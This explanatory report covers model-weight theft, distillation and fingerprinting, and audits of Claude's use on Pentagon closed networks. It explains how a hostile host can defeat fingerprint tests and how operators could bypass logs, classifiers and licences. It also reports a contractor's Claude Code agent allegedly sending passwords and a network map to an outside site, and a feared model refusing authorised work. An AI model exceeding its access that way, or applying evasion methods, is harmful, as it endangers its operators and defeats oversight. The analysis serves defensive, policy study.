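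A model trained to imitate another may also not learn to refuse the requests that the original refuses. Someone who collects Claude's programming answers as training data has little reason to keep the requests Claude turned down, so the data may contain no refusals.

RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, but the experts agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. RAND recommends limiting how many requests each set of credentials can make at level 3, though a network of thousands of accounts can get around that limit.

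### When a government already hosts the model

The defences described so far assume that the developer, or a cloud provider working with it, guards the weights. On a closed government network, the government and its contractors guard them instead. They control the access logs, any limits on outgoing data, and any server they might install to check answers for hidden weights.

An engineer could therefore copy Claude Gov from one classified server to another without Anthropic noticing. Copying a terabyte takes 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit link, which is common inside data centres. Hardware that keeps weights encrypted even while the model runs could make copying harder, but an ordinary server wouldn't prevent it.

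Many of these copies would be legitimate, since operators make them as backups or to serve more users. Even if Anthropic could see every copy, it would need the contract to tell which ones were allowed. The contract might limit the model to certain systems or require the customer to delete it when the licence ends.

A requirement to delete the model would be particularly hard to check, because a customer can stop using a model and still have a copy on a backup disk. The Pentagon said in October 2026 that it had stopped using Claude, but Anthropic would have to rely on the Pentagon and its contractors to tell it whether any copies remained. There is no public evidence that anyone deliberately kept one.

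If a contractor or cloud host manages the weights, the department would need that company's help to copy them. The company might refuse, because other developers would hesitate to trust it if it had given away Anthropic's weights. The government would then need to persuade the company to help, order it to, or break into its systems.

RAND mostly considers foreign states that steal weights secretly. It warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home. A government that already runs the servers may not need an intelligence service to take the weights.

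Such a government could also distil the model by recording the answers Claude Gov gives on the government's own network and using them to train another model. It would not need to open any fraudulent accounts. Anthropic might not find out unless someone told it or it found signs of Claude's answers in the new model.

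## Can a developer recognise its model in someone else's service?

Someone who sells access to a stolen model can rename it, and an agency may run one internally without naming it, so a developer can't rely on names to find copies. If it suspects copying, it looks for a fingerprint, a feature of the model's weights or answers by which it can recognise the model elsewhere.

Outsiders have exposed at least one copy by questioning it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Llama3-V, released in 2024, was derived from a Chinese open model without proper credit. Llama3-V's developers withdrew it after members of the public questioned it and noticed the resemblance.

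A developer is in a much stronger position if it can inspect the suspect model's weights (white-box access) than if it can only send questions to the service and read the answers (black-box access).

### With the weights in hand

The developer can inspect the weights if someone has published them, as happened with LLaMA and Miqu, or perhaps if a court orders the other side to produce them. Training starts from random weights, so models trained separately end up with quite different weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights much less, so a fine-tuned copy stays recognisably close to the original.

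A copier can rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers, so comparing the two files number by number can miss a copy. For example, swapping two rows in one matrix and the matching two columns in the next leaves the model's output the same. Better methods compare properties that such rearrangement doesn't change. *SELF* (2025) uses singular values and eigenvalues, which summarise what a matrix does to its input. In a test on 65 models from seven families, it recognised 97.9% of related models with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An older weight comparison, HuRef-ICS, recognised 88.8%. REEF, which compares the models' internal activity on the same text, recognised 62.7%. All three missed a model whose makers had blended in only a little of the original.

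These methods may not work as well on models that also handle images. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that white-box methods developed for text models were much worse at identifying multimodal ones.

### Asking the suspect model

A developer that can't inspect a service's weights can test for a secret it planted in its model before release. To plant one, it picks a question that nobody would ask by accident and fine-tunes the model to give a particular answer. Nasery and colleagues describe one scheme that teaches a model the names of the protagonists of novels that don't exist. If a suspect service names the right character, it is probably running that model or one derived from it.

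The developer can also look for quirks the model already has. LLMmap, a widely used tool, sends the service a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. This works even on a model the developer delivered years ago, since it requires no change to the weights. But the same model can answer a question differently each time, and LLMmap can only match the answers to models in its collection.

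Some services also report token probabilities, which can reveal that a model has memorised a text even if it never writes the text out, but a thief has little reason to report them.

### Twenty secret questions

Suppose a developer has planted answers to 20 secret questions. An unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each answer, and the developer will treat a service as a copy if at least three answers match. For an unrelated model:

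No matches: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 81.8%

One match: 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 16.5%

Two matches: 190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 1.6%

Three or more: ≈ 0.1%

(There are 190 ways to choose two questions out of 20.) Now suppose the service does run a copy of the developer's model, but the copier has fine-tuned it so much that each planted answer has only a 40% chance of surviving.

Fewer than three matches: 0.6²⁰ + 20 × 0.4 × 0.6¹⁹ + 190 × 0.4² × 0.6¹⁸ ≈ 0.4%

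Three or more: ≈ 99.6%

The test would therefore catch nearly every copy, even after the copier had destroyed most of the planted answers. But a developer that tested 10,000 honest services would wrongly accuse about ten of them. Requiring four matches would cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.004% and still catch 98.4% of copies.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. If the planted answers all follow one pattern, and one unrelated model in 100 happens to follow it too, each question still has a 1% chance of a match, but the false-alarm rate is now 1%, ten times higher. Dependence can also lower the detection rate. If copiers' changes wipe out either all the planted answers or none, an average survival rate of 40% means the developer catches only 40% of copies.

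Ordinary hosting choices can also break the assumption. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers run the same model with different default instructions and levels of randomness, which shift all of a service's answers together. A developer should therefore measure false alarms on whole services with many different settings, not just multiply the rates for single questions.

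### Marks made of memories

The 40% in the example is made up, but several research teams have measured how well planted marks survive fine-tuning, pruning (deleting weights that seem unimportant) or merging (blending the model's weights with another model's).

Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, fine-tuned models on 100 ordinary news texts. To test a suspect, they replace some words in each text with similar ones and measure how far the text's probability drops. The drop is larger in a model that has memorised the exact wording. Since some texts would produce a large drop in any model, they subtract the drop in a reference model trained on similar news:

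score = drop in suspect model − drop in reference model

*KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only a suspect model's answers, not its token probabilities. The researchers trained models on more than 300 short texts about two invented families. The tester gives the suspect model the first half of a text and checks how much its continuation overlaps with the real second half.

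In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to stop giving the answers to 100 questions that it had answered confidently. If a suspect model also fails to give those answers, that counts as evidence of copying.

| | EverTracer | KinGuard | ForgetMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Token probabilities | Answers | Answers or token probabilities |
| Models tested (7–8 billion weights) | Falcon, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 |
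| What the percentages below measure | Planted texts recognised, with 5% false alarms | Chance that a planted text scores higher than an ordinary one (50% is guessing) | Questions on which the old answer is missing |
| Unaltered copy | 97–100% | 100% | 100% |
| After fine-tuning | 15–98% | 62–100% | 82–87% after 1,000 steps, 18–23% after 20,000 |
| After pruning | 13–72% | Not tested | Not tested |
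| After merging | Still detectable when the marked model made up 10% of the blend | Close to 100% | 2–100%, depending on the method and the blend |

The percentages aren't comparable across columns, and some are better or worse than they look. For example, EverTracer recognised 13 of its 100 planted texts after one kind of pruning. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an unmarked model would match about five. If the texts are independent, it would match 13 or more only about 0.15% of the time, so 13 matches are still fairly strong evidence.

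KinGuard's lowest score, 62% for a fine-tuned Llama 2, is less convincing because a Llama 2 that had never seen the family stories scored 55%. Xu and colleagues also don't set a threshold with a known false-alarm rate for whole models, which a developer would need before accusing anyone.

ForgetMark has a different problem, because a model that could never answer the questions looks the same as one trained to forget the answers. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing questions with confident answers, and they set their thresholds so that unrelated models caused almost no false alarms. A developer would still want to test the questions on many other models, particularly weak ones. Further training also tends to restore the forgotten answers, which explains why the mark fades after 20,000 steps.

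### Changing a word and watching the answer

ZeroPrint, which Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, developed, doesn't plant anything. It measures how a model's answers change when the question changes slightly. The reasoning starts from a single unit of a neural network:

Y = f(WX + K)

X is the input, Y is the output, W is a weight, K is a constant and f is a function that bends the result. The rate at which the output changes with the input is:

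dY/dX = W × f′(WX + K)

In the first formula, W appears only inside f, which can blur information about it, while in the second, W also multiplies the result directly. Shao and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this rate of change carries more than four times as much information about W as the output does. The proof covers one unit, not a whole language model, so it only makes the idea plausible.

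A tester can't compute the rate of change without the weights but can estimate it from questions and answers (a "zeroth-order" estimate). ZeroPrint takes two requests to complete a piece of code and makes four variants of each by swapping in similar words. It sends each of the ten requests 20 times to average out randomness. An embedding model turns the requests and answers into numbers, and ZeroPrint finds the matrix J that best fits:

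change in answer ≈ J × change in request

The matrix J is the fingerprint. If two models' matrices are similar enough, one model probably derives from the other.

In a test on 149 models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights, including fine-tuned, merged and distilled ones, ZeroPrint recognised 36.6% of related models at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of four other question-based methods recognised 32.9%. REEF, which needs access to the model's internals, recognised 63.4%. It scored about the same in the *SELF* test, so the two studies can be roughly compared, and the comparison suggests that the best weight-comparison method finds well over twice as many copies as ZeroPrint. ZeroPrint does better with more variants of each request, but a suspicious host may notice them if there are too many.

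### A host that tries to hide the model

Most of these tests assume that the copier alters the model for reasons other than avoiding detection. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten published schemes from the position of a host that knows how the fingerprinting works, but not the secret questions, and wants to avoid detection while keeping the model useful to its customers.

The schemes that rely on memorised answers failed almost completely. A model tends to assign unusually high probability to an answer that its developer has trained it to memorise, and a host that controls the model can detect this and interfere. Schemes that use near-gibberish questions failed too, because a host can recognise and refuse them. In total, nine of the ten schemes failed on 94% to 100% of their secret questions, usually with less than a 10% loss in the model's usefulness.

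The tenth scheme hides a statistical pattern, or watermark, in the model's answers on one subject, such as health. It failed on 65% of questions, so it worked on 35%. The developer can recover much of the difference by asking more questions. If the questions are independent, the 20-question test would catch:

With 6% of answers surviving: ≈ 11% of copies

With 35% of answers surviving: ≈ 99% of copies

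The second figure fits the watermark scheme reasonably well, because the scheme's threshold also gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% per question. But independence is doubtful here, because a host that works out which subject carries the watermark could block all the questions at once.

Nasery and colleagues conclude that developers should design fingerprints to withstand a hostile host from the start. Secret questions should look like ordinary ones, and the planted answers shouldn't stand out in the model's probabilities. The test shouldn't require an exact match to the planted answer. Each fingerprint should be independent of the others, so that a host that finds one can't work out the rest.

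Their experiments used chat models with up to about 8 billion weights, none of which used tools or reasoned at length before answering. They also didn't attack EverTracer, KinGuard, ForgetMark or ZeroPrint. The first three use natural text and don't depend on a fixed answer, so they already follow some of this advice. ZeroPrint's inventors reworded its questions and added noise to the answers, and its fingerprint changed little. But the defences against fine-tuning also did well in their inventors' tests before other researchers attacked them, so relying on these results now would be unwise.

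### Checking what a reseller sells

Unlike a thief, a reseller wants customers to believe that they are getting the famous model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *Real Money, Fake Models*) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services researchers had used in 187 academic papers. The team used LLMmap to check 24 model offerings from three of the resellers, and 11 failed. The "GPT-5" sold by two resellers answered more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model from China. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

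Zhang and colleagues also tested LLMmap on six services they had set up themselves, three honest and three dishonest. It wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. If all 24 offerings had been honest, a 3% false-alarm rate would have produced fewer than one failure on average, so most of the 11 failures are probably real. However, the test services covered only three kinds of substitution. The researchers also caution that a match supports a claim about which model is running but doesn't prove it.

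A reseller can make model substitution harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses this and other evasion strategies. API-TAIL tries to detect such partial substitution by scoring how surprising each answer would be from the claimed model, correcting for settings that shift all the answers together, and counting the answers that still look unusual. Using 200 requests, it caught services that substituted another model for 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, but never caught the substitution in one of the other three. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time.

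*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that is hard for a provider to recognise because it uses natural questions and needs only one request for each. When *API-TAIL* adapted this test to allow for the same range of honest settings, the adapted test caught none of the 10% substitutions. Both tests require running the claimed model locally, which is a problem for most outsiders who want to check a closed model, but not for its developer.

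A developer could use such an audit to find out whether a reseller offers its model. If the reseller passes, it probably hasn't stolen the weights, since forwarding customers' requests to an ordinary account is much easier. The developer can check by sending the reseller a distinctive question and searching its own logs for that question. If the question appears there, the developer can close the account that sent it. If it doesn't, the reseller may have its own copy of the model, or it may be buying access through a cloud provider whose logs the developer can't read.

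### Do marks pass into an imitation?

Most fingerprints are much less useful against distillation. A student model has its own weights, so comparing them with the teacher's shows little unless the student began as a copy of the teacher. The student would learn a planted answer only if the training data included the secret question, and someone who collects programming answers is unlikely to ask about an imaginary novel. ZeroPrint's test included distilled models, but the overall detection rate doesn't show how well ZeroPrint detected them.

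A watermark on the teacher's answers has a better chance of passing to the student. *AdaptPrint* (2026) draws the usual distinction that a fingerprint typically comes from a model's own characteristics, while a developer deliberately adds a watermark to the model's answers or to the way it generates them. In one common scheme, a secret rule uses each word to decide which words count as "green" next, and the model slightly favours those. The preference is too small for a reader to notice, but someone who knows the rule can detect it by counting the green words.

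Suppose half of all words are green, and a model writes 200 words. Without a watermark, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 7:

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1

If 130 words are green, the count is more than four standard deviations above the expected number. If the words are independent of one another, that would happen by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 texts.

If all the teacher's answers contain the watermark, the harvested training data contains it too, whatever questions the copier asked. A student model can learn such a pattern. In the watermark scheme that Nasery and colleagues attacked, the developer trains the model to imitate watermarked word probabilities. The student is less certain to learn the pattern when the copier sees only the text and mixes it with a lot of other data.

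Even a clear pattern wouldn't prove deliberate harvesting. People publish chatbot answers on websites, and a model trained on those pages might pick up the watermark even if its developer never queried the teacher. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes more generally that text watermarks are not enough to establish which model someone has copied.

### A different mark for each copy

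A developer that delivers its weights to several organisations could plant a different set of secret questions and answers in each copy. If a copy leaked, the developer could ask it each set of questions and see which set produced the planted answers. This could have shown, for example, which of Mistral's early-access customers the Miqu file came from.

More marks give the developer more chances to accuse someone wrongly. Suppose it has marked 50 copies, each with 20 questions, and tests an unrelated model for all 50 marks.

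Three matches needed: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% chance of at least one false accusation

Four matches needed: 50 × 0.004% ≈ 0.2%

Two customers could also work together. They could find the marks by looking for differences between their weights, and weaken both marks by averaging the two copies. Nasery and colleagues note that earlier research has examined such collusion. Averaging might not remove the marks, since EverTracer's mark survived in a blend where the marked model made up only 10%. The developer could then find traces of both marks in the averaged copy and identify both customers.

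Marking each copy of the weights differently works best when a small number of recipients each hold a copy, such as cloud providers and government networks. Customers with hosted access normally share one copy, so a mark in the weights can't distinguish between them. A mark also identifies only the copy, not the person who took it, who might be an employee, a contractor or a hacker.

A government might also object to the marks. Planted answers are a harmless but hidden behaviour, and the US government argued in court that Anthropic might secretly tamper with Claude before delivering it. A developer in that position would have to plant the marks before delivery, and would be wise to tell the customer that they exist while keeping the questions secret.

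All the question-based tests require sending questions to the suspect service, and EverTracer also requires token probabilities. A developer can usually get the access it needs to a public reseller by opening an account. But Anthropic can't send questions to a model on the Pentagon's closed network. If the department kept a copy of Claude Gov after its licence ended, or moved one to a system the contract didn't cover, Anthropic couldn't run even the 20-question test unless someone with access agreed to ask the questions and pass on the answers.

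## What could reveal or prevent use inside a closed network?

Anthropic cannot question or monitor a model on the Pentagon's closed network, so most of what outsiders know about Claude's use there comes from lawsuits and from people who spoke about it. Technical measures could reveal more, but the government would have to agree to them before receiving the model.

### What Anthropic asked Palantir

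Officials monitoring the seizure of Nicolás Maduro on January 3 had Claude on their screens through Palantir's platform, according to Albergotti. Soon after, someone from Anthropic discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular check-ins.

A senior defence official told Albergotti that the Palantir executive reported the conversation out of alarm that Anthropic might resist the use of its technology in a military operation. Anthropic's spokesman called the Pentagon's account "false". He said the company had not discussed the operation with any industry partner, or expressed concerns to one, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

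That denial doesn't rule out a technical conversation, so both accounts may describe the same exchange. Someone might ask how the model had performed that night as routine support, and an executive whose company depends on the military might hear the question as an objection. The court record doesn't settle the matter. In a March 2 memo, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic's "leadership" had questioned the use of its technology. He later explained that he meant a comment by one unnamed executive to a software vendor, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

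The Pentagon's account is good evidence that the department thought Anthropic disapproved, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic said, because it passed from the executive to an official and then to a reporter. Neither account describes what Claude did during the raid. Albergotti thought Claude played no meaningful role, because the technology wasn't good enough yet.

Nine days after the raid, Hegseth said in a speech that the department would not employ AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", which Albergotti took as a reference to Anthropic.

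### Press sources, contractors and courts

The fullest public description of Claude's military use comes from former officials and contractors who spoke to the BBC, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline. They said Claude was embedded in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-run platform that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. Analysts used Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

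Several people gave overlapping accounts, so the general picture is probably right. The BBC's questions also prompted the Pentagon to announce that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the sources could not show whether anyone had broken Anthropic's terms. "Identifying potential military targets" might mean sorting images for an analyst who checks each one, or producing a list that nobody checks. One source had only seen a demonstration by Palantir, which shows what the product can do but not how anyone used it against Iran.

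Official statements also need careful reading. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview of November 20, in which Michael was asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all and answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". That is narrower than the Pentagon's October statement, though he may have been speaking loosely. He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, but *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, lists it among the uses Anthropic had allowed.

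Sources can also reveal use that the government may not have noticed. International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* relays an October investigation by WIRED. A contractor allegedly connected a personal Claude Code account to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies used. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, but it has not said whether it denies that the connection took place.

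The system was on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which connects to the internet. The Pentagon's classified networks, SIPRNet and JWICS, do not connect to outside networks, so a personal account could not have worked there. If the allegations are true, Anthropic may have been better able to see this use than the Pentagon was, because requests from a personal account ordinarily go to Anthropic's servers. But Anthropic would have had to recognise from the requests whose network the agent was on.

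A lawsuit can make public documents that no reporter could get. In the California case, the government publicly filed its whole administrative record, including Michael's memo and his emails with Dario Amodei. Anthropic first learned the factual basis for its designation from that case. The Washington record includes press articles identifying the disputed operation as the Maduro raid, but RedState reports that Anthropic itself submitted them, so their inclusion doesn't independently confirm the identification.

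Courts also look only at what a case requires. The two cases were mainly about what Anthropic might do to the government and why the government had punished it, so the judges didn't need to know what officers had typed into Claude, and no prompts became public. If a case did depend on the prompts, the government could argue that releasing them would endanger national security.

### Sealed logs

A log can be useful to an auditor without leaving the closed network. The operator could record every request, along with the user and the time, and seal the record so that nobody can change it unnoticed. One way to do this uses a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number. Finding different data that gives the same number is practically impossible. Each day's seal also covers the previous one:

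today's seal = hash(yesterday's seal, today's log)

Suppose the operator gives the developer each day's seal, which is 32 bytes long. The developer can't read any prompts from it. But if someone deletes a request from the March log in June, the recalculated seals for that day in March and every later day won't match the developer's copies, and an auditor who compares them will notice.

The auditor doesn't have to read the whole log. If one request in 1,000 breaks the terms, a random sample of 3,000 will probably include at least one of them:

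1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If only one request in 100,000 breaks the terms, the same sample will probably miss them all:

1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

A random sample would therefore probably catch a routine surveillance programme but not a single forbidden operation. To find a single operation, the auditor would need a tip, perhaps from the press, about which day to check. These figures also depend on the auditor recognising a violation on sight. Since it is rarely possible to tell the purpose of a prompt from the prompt alone, the log should also record the user's office and the task.

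The seals show that nobody has changed the log since the operator sealed it, but they can't show that the log was complete. The operator could run a second copy of the model with logging turned off. The government also has a reasonable objection to long-term logs, because a full record of what its military asks the model would be very valuable to a foreign spy.

### Classifiers on site

The monitor on Claude Gov already scores prompts on the closed network, without blocking them or reporting to Anthropic. A classifier there could also alert a lawyer in the department or send the developer a monthly count of high-risk prompts. The count would reveal little about operations, but the developer couldn't tell how many were false alarms.

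The classifier could block requests instead, but its mistakes would then do more harm. If users send 100,000 legitimate requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, it will block 100. Some of those could come from soldiers who need an answer immediately.

Classifiers also need updates as users find new ways to phrase things and take on new tasks. On an isolated network, the developer would have to submit each update to the department and wait for approval. The people who run the server could also turn the classifier off.

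### Attestation and encrypted weights

A developer could make it harder to turn off a classifier or a log by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to servers that run approved software. This relies on attestation, a signed statement from hardware that says which software it is running. A typical design works like this:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate that lets others check the chip's signatures.
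2. The developer encrypts the weights before delivering them. The government can store the file, but nobody can run the model without the decryption key.
3. When a server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. This includes the program that runs the model, the classifier and the logging program.
4. A separate machine, the key server, holds the decryption key. It sends the chip a new random number. The chip replies with a signed report containing that number, the software hash and a fresh public key. The matching private key stays inside the chip's protected environment.
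5. The key server checks the signature, the random number and the software hash.
6. If all three are correct, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the chip's public key and sends it. Only the protected environment on that chip can open it. The server then decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

The signature shows that the report comes from a genuine chip, and the random number shows that the report isn't a recording of an old one. The hash identifies the software. If the encryption also protects the file against changes, successful decryption shows that the server has loaded the developer's unaltered model.

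The report identifies the chip but not the building it is in. The developer could release the key only to chips listed for a particular data centre, but someone might move the chips. Response times could help a little in checking their location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 100 kilometres from the key server. That rules out another continent but not another office in the same city.

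None of the steps shows what a request is for, because the approved software runs the same way for permitted and forbidden uses. Attestation can show that the server loaded the classifier, but the classifier works only from the text. Attestation also doesn't control what happens to an answer after it leaves the server.

The measures compare as follows (the next part explains expiring licences).

| | Which model is running? | Where? | For what purpose? |
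|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed log | As the operator recorded it | As the operator recorded it | Partly, from the requests and the stated task |
| On-site classifier | No | No | A guess from the text |
| Attestation and key release | Yes, on servers that received the key | Which chip, but not which building | No |
| Expiring licence | Yes, if tied to attestation | How many servers asked to renew | No |

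An isolated network makes key release harder, because its servers can't contact a key server at the developer's office. A cleared employee could carry the reports and keys between the network and the developer on a disk. That delay might be acceptable for a new installation but not for a server that restarts during an operation. The key server could instead be inside the network, but if the government ran it, the government could approve any software.

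The developer and the department could each hold half of the decryption key. Neither could then start a new server alone, but the developer still couldn't stop one that was already running. The arrangement would also fail if the chips' owner could extract the keys in a laboratory, which a powerful government may be able to do.

### Licences that expire

A developer can also deliver a model with a licence that must be renewed. The simplest kind is a signed file with an end date, which the software checks when it starts. This does little if the customer has unencrypted weights, because other software can run them without checking the licence. The weights therefore have to be encrypted, and the server has to erase the decryption key when the licence expires. The server also needs a clock that its owner can't set back.

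If each licence lasts 90 days and the developer decides at a random moment to stop renewing it, the model will run for another 45 days on average, and 90 at most. That may be too little time for a customer to replace a model it has built into its systems. The Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such tools "are not just plug and play".

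Renewals would also give the developer some information about the model's use. If 40 servers renewed in June and none did in September, the developer would know that the customer had either stopped using the model or found a way around the licence.

But an expiring licence lets a developer shut its model down after a delay. If Anthropic had delivered Claude Gov with one, the government would have had evidence for its claim that the company could shut the model down. The Washington appeals court also held that a supplier's motive doesn't matter under the 2018 Act, so a supplier that used such a licence might be easier to exclude than Anthropic was.

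### What OpenAI says it kept

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes some of the contract, OpenAI claims to have kept considerable technical control over its models on classified networks. The department still signed the agreement, which the two sides reached on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic.

OpenAI's contract with the government allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI lists three uses it won't support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as one on board a drone). OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards, including classifiers it can update, and has full discretion over them. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers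 are "in the loop". OpenAI says this set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

These claims come only from OpenAI. Its post doesn't explain whether the classifiers' results leave the classified cloud, or whether a classifier can block a request during an operation. "In the loop" could mean reading suspicious prompts or advising on how to improve the safeguards.

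Amodei didn't believe the safeguards would work. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, he called them "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about them. The California court quotes only fragments of the memo, without the technical reasoning. Amodei also had an obvious interest in the matter, since he wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon dropped his company and turned to a competitor.

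In its post, OpenAI answers objections like his by arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on an edge device. This is reasonable for a drone that has to keep working after losing its connection, but weaker for a weapon that receives targets over a network, since a model in a data centre could choose them. The BBC's account of Maven suggests that cloud models already help with at least part of that work.

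OpenAI also says that its limits would still apply if the law changed, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. The published extract specifies a dated version only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The clause on human control applies wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires such control, and the department can rewrite its own policy. Other parts of the contract may settle whether later changes would affect the limits.

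On March 2, OpenAI announced stronger contract wording that forbids deliberate tracking of people in the United States, including with personal data bought from companies. The National Security Agency and the department's other intelligence agencies can't use the service without a new agreement. Covering bought data was a real improvement, since it could otherwise have been an easy way around the limit. But the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance, so it doesn't clearly address Amodei's worry about a model that collects more than its user intended.

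If OpenAI's account is right, OpenAI has more control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The department still treated Anthropic as the danger. The department may have trusted OpenAI more because it had agreed to "all lawful purposes", or OpenAI's safeguards may be weaker in practice than they sound.

Less is public about the terms for Google and xAI. Like OpenAI, xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful uses" for classified work. Google and xAI also reportedly removed some restrictions from their models, which would fit OpenAI's claim that other labs had weakened their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, though OpenAI doesn't name those labs. The reports don't establish who runs any classifiers on Google's or xAI's models, or whether the companies' staff can see the results.

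### A supplier that could stop a model

The government's main objection is that a supplier with the power to stop a model might use it while soldiers are depending on that model. Albergotti gives the example of Elon Musk, who reportedly cut off his Starlink satellite service during a Ukrainian military operation because he feared escalation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised the California decision for giving too little weight to this kind of uncertainty. (AFPI is the America First Policy Institute, a group aligned with Trump.)

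The Washington appeals court extended the worry to training. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. A log or an expiring licence would not address that fear, because the refusals would be in the model's weights.

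Albergotti compares the supplier to a maker of fighter jets, which may warn that a plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but doesn't demand a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison works fairly well for Anthropic's concern that Claude would make mistakes in autonomous warfare, but less well for surveillance, where the limit protects people who have no say in how the military uses the product.

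The objection is strong against expiring licences and classifiers that block requests, but much weaker against sealed logs, because an auditor who reads them months after an operation can't interrupt it. The government can still argue that every extra reader could leak secrets, or that a supplier who learns of a use it dislikes will try to stop the next one. The second argument has some support, since Anthropic did want to prevent two uses.

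Auditors with security clearances would reduce the risk of leaks. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance, but a clearance doesn't entitle anyone to see a particular file, so the contract would have to grant access. The auditors could read the logs and tell the developer only whether they had found a serious breach. The developer could trust their answer only if the department couldn't replace them when it disliked their findings.

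The department's inspector general already has staff with security clearances and legal powers to demand records. But US law lets the defence secretary block an inspector general's inquiry into intelligence or operational plans on national security grounds, with notice to Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. Even an independent inspector general might see little reason to enforce a company's contract terms.

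Reports to Congress would put the information before people who can hold hearings and withhold money, but such reports may contain little. In the Anthropic case, Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work. He sent six identical notices that didn't discuss any such measures. Even if a committee received a candid classified report, it might be unable to share it with the developer.

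Contractors could have a duty to report breaches themselves. Some defence contractors must already report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours. WIRED's sources said Accenture should have done so in the Claude Code case, but it isn't clear that the rule applied. Such a duty also works only if the contractor admits that something happened.

A developer could also agree never to interfere with a delivered model, but supply the next version only if the auditors had found no serious breach. Soldiers would not lose a tool that was working, and even Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. This seems the most workable compromise, though it is slow. If new versions arrive every six months, a breach that begins the day after a delivery could continue for six months before the developer can respond, and for longer if the government is happy with the old version. The developer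 would also take a legal risk, because the Washington court counted Anthropic's influence over future versions against the company.

### When the user owns the hardware

A government that owns the hardware and controls the network can refuse all of these measures. The developer's only choice is then whether to deliver the model. If the developer delivers unencrypted weights, the government can load a second copy on servers that the auditors never see. A gap between logged use and the approved servers' capacity may prove little. If those servers can process 500 million tokens a day and the log records 100 million, the rest could be idle capacity or unlogged use. Electricity records might help tell them apart, but the government also keeps those records.

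A hidden copy still needs engineers to install it and analysts to use it. Any of them could tell the inspector general, a congressional committee or a reporter. Several of the BBC's sources insisted on anonymity because they weren't authorised to speak, and their account of Claude in Maven appeared seven months after the war with Iran began.
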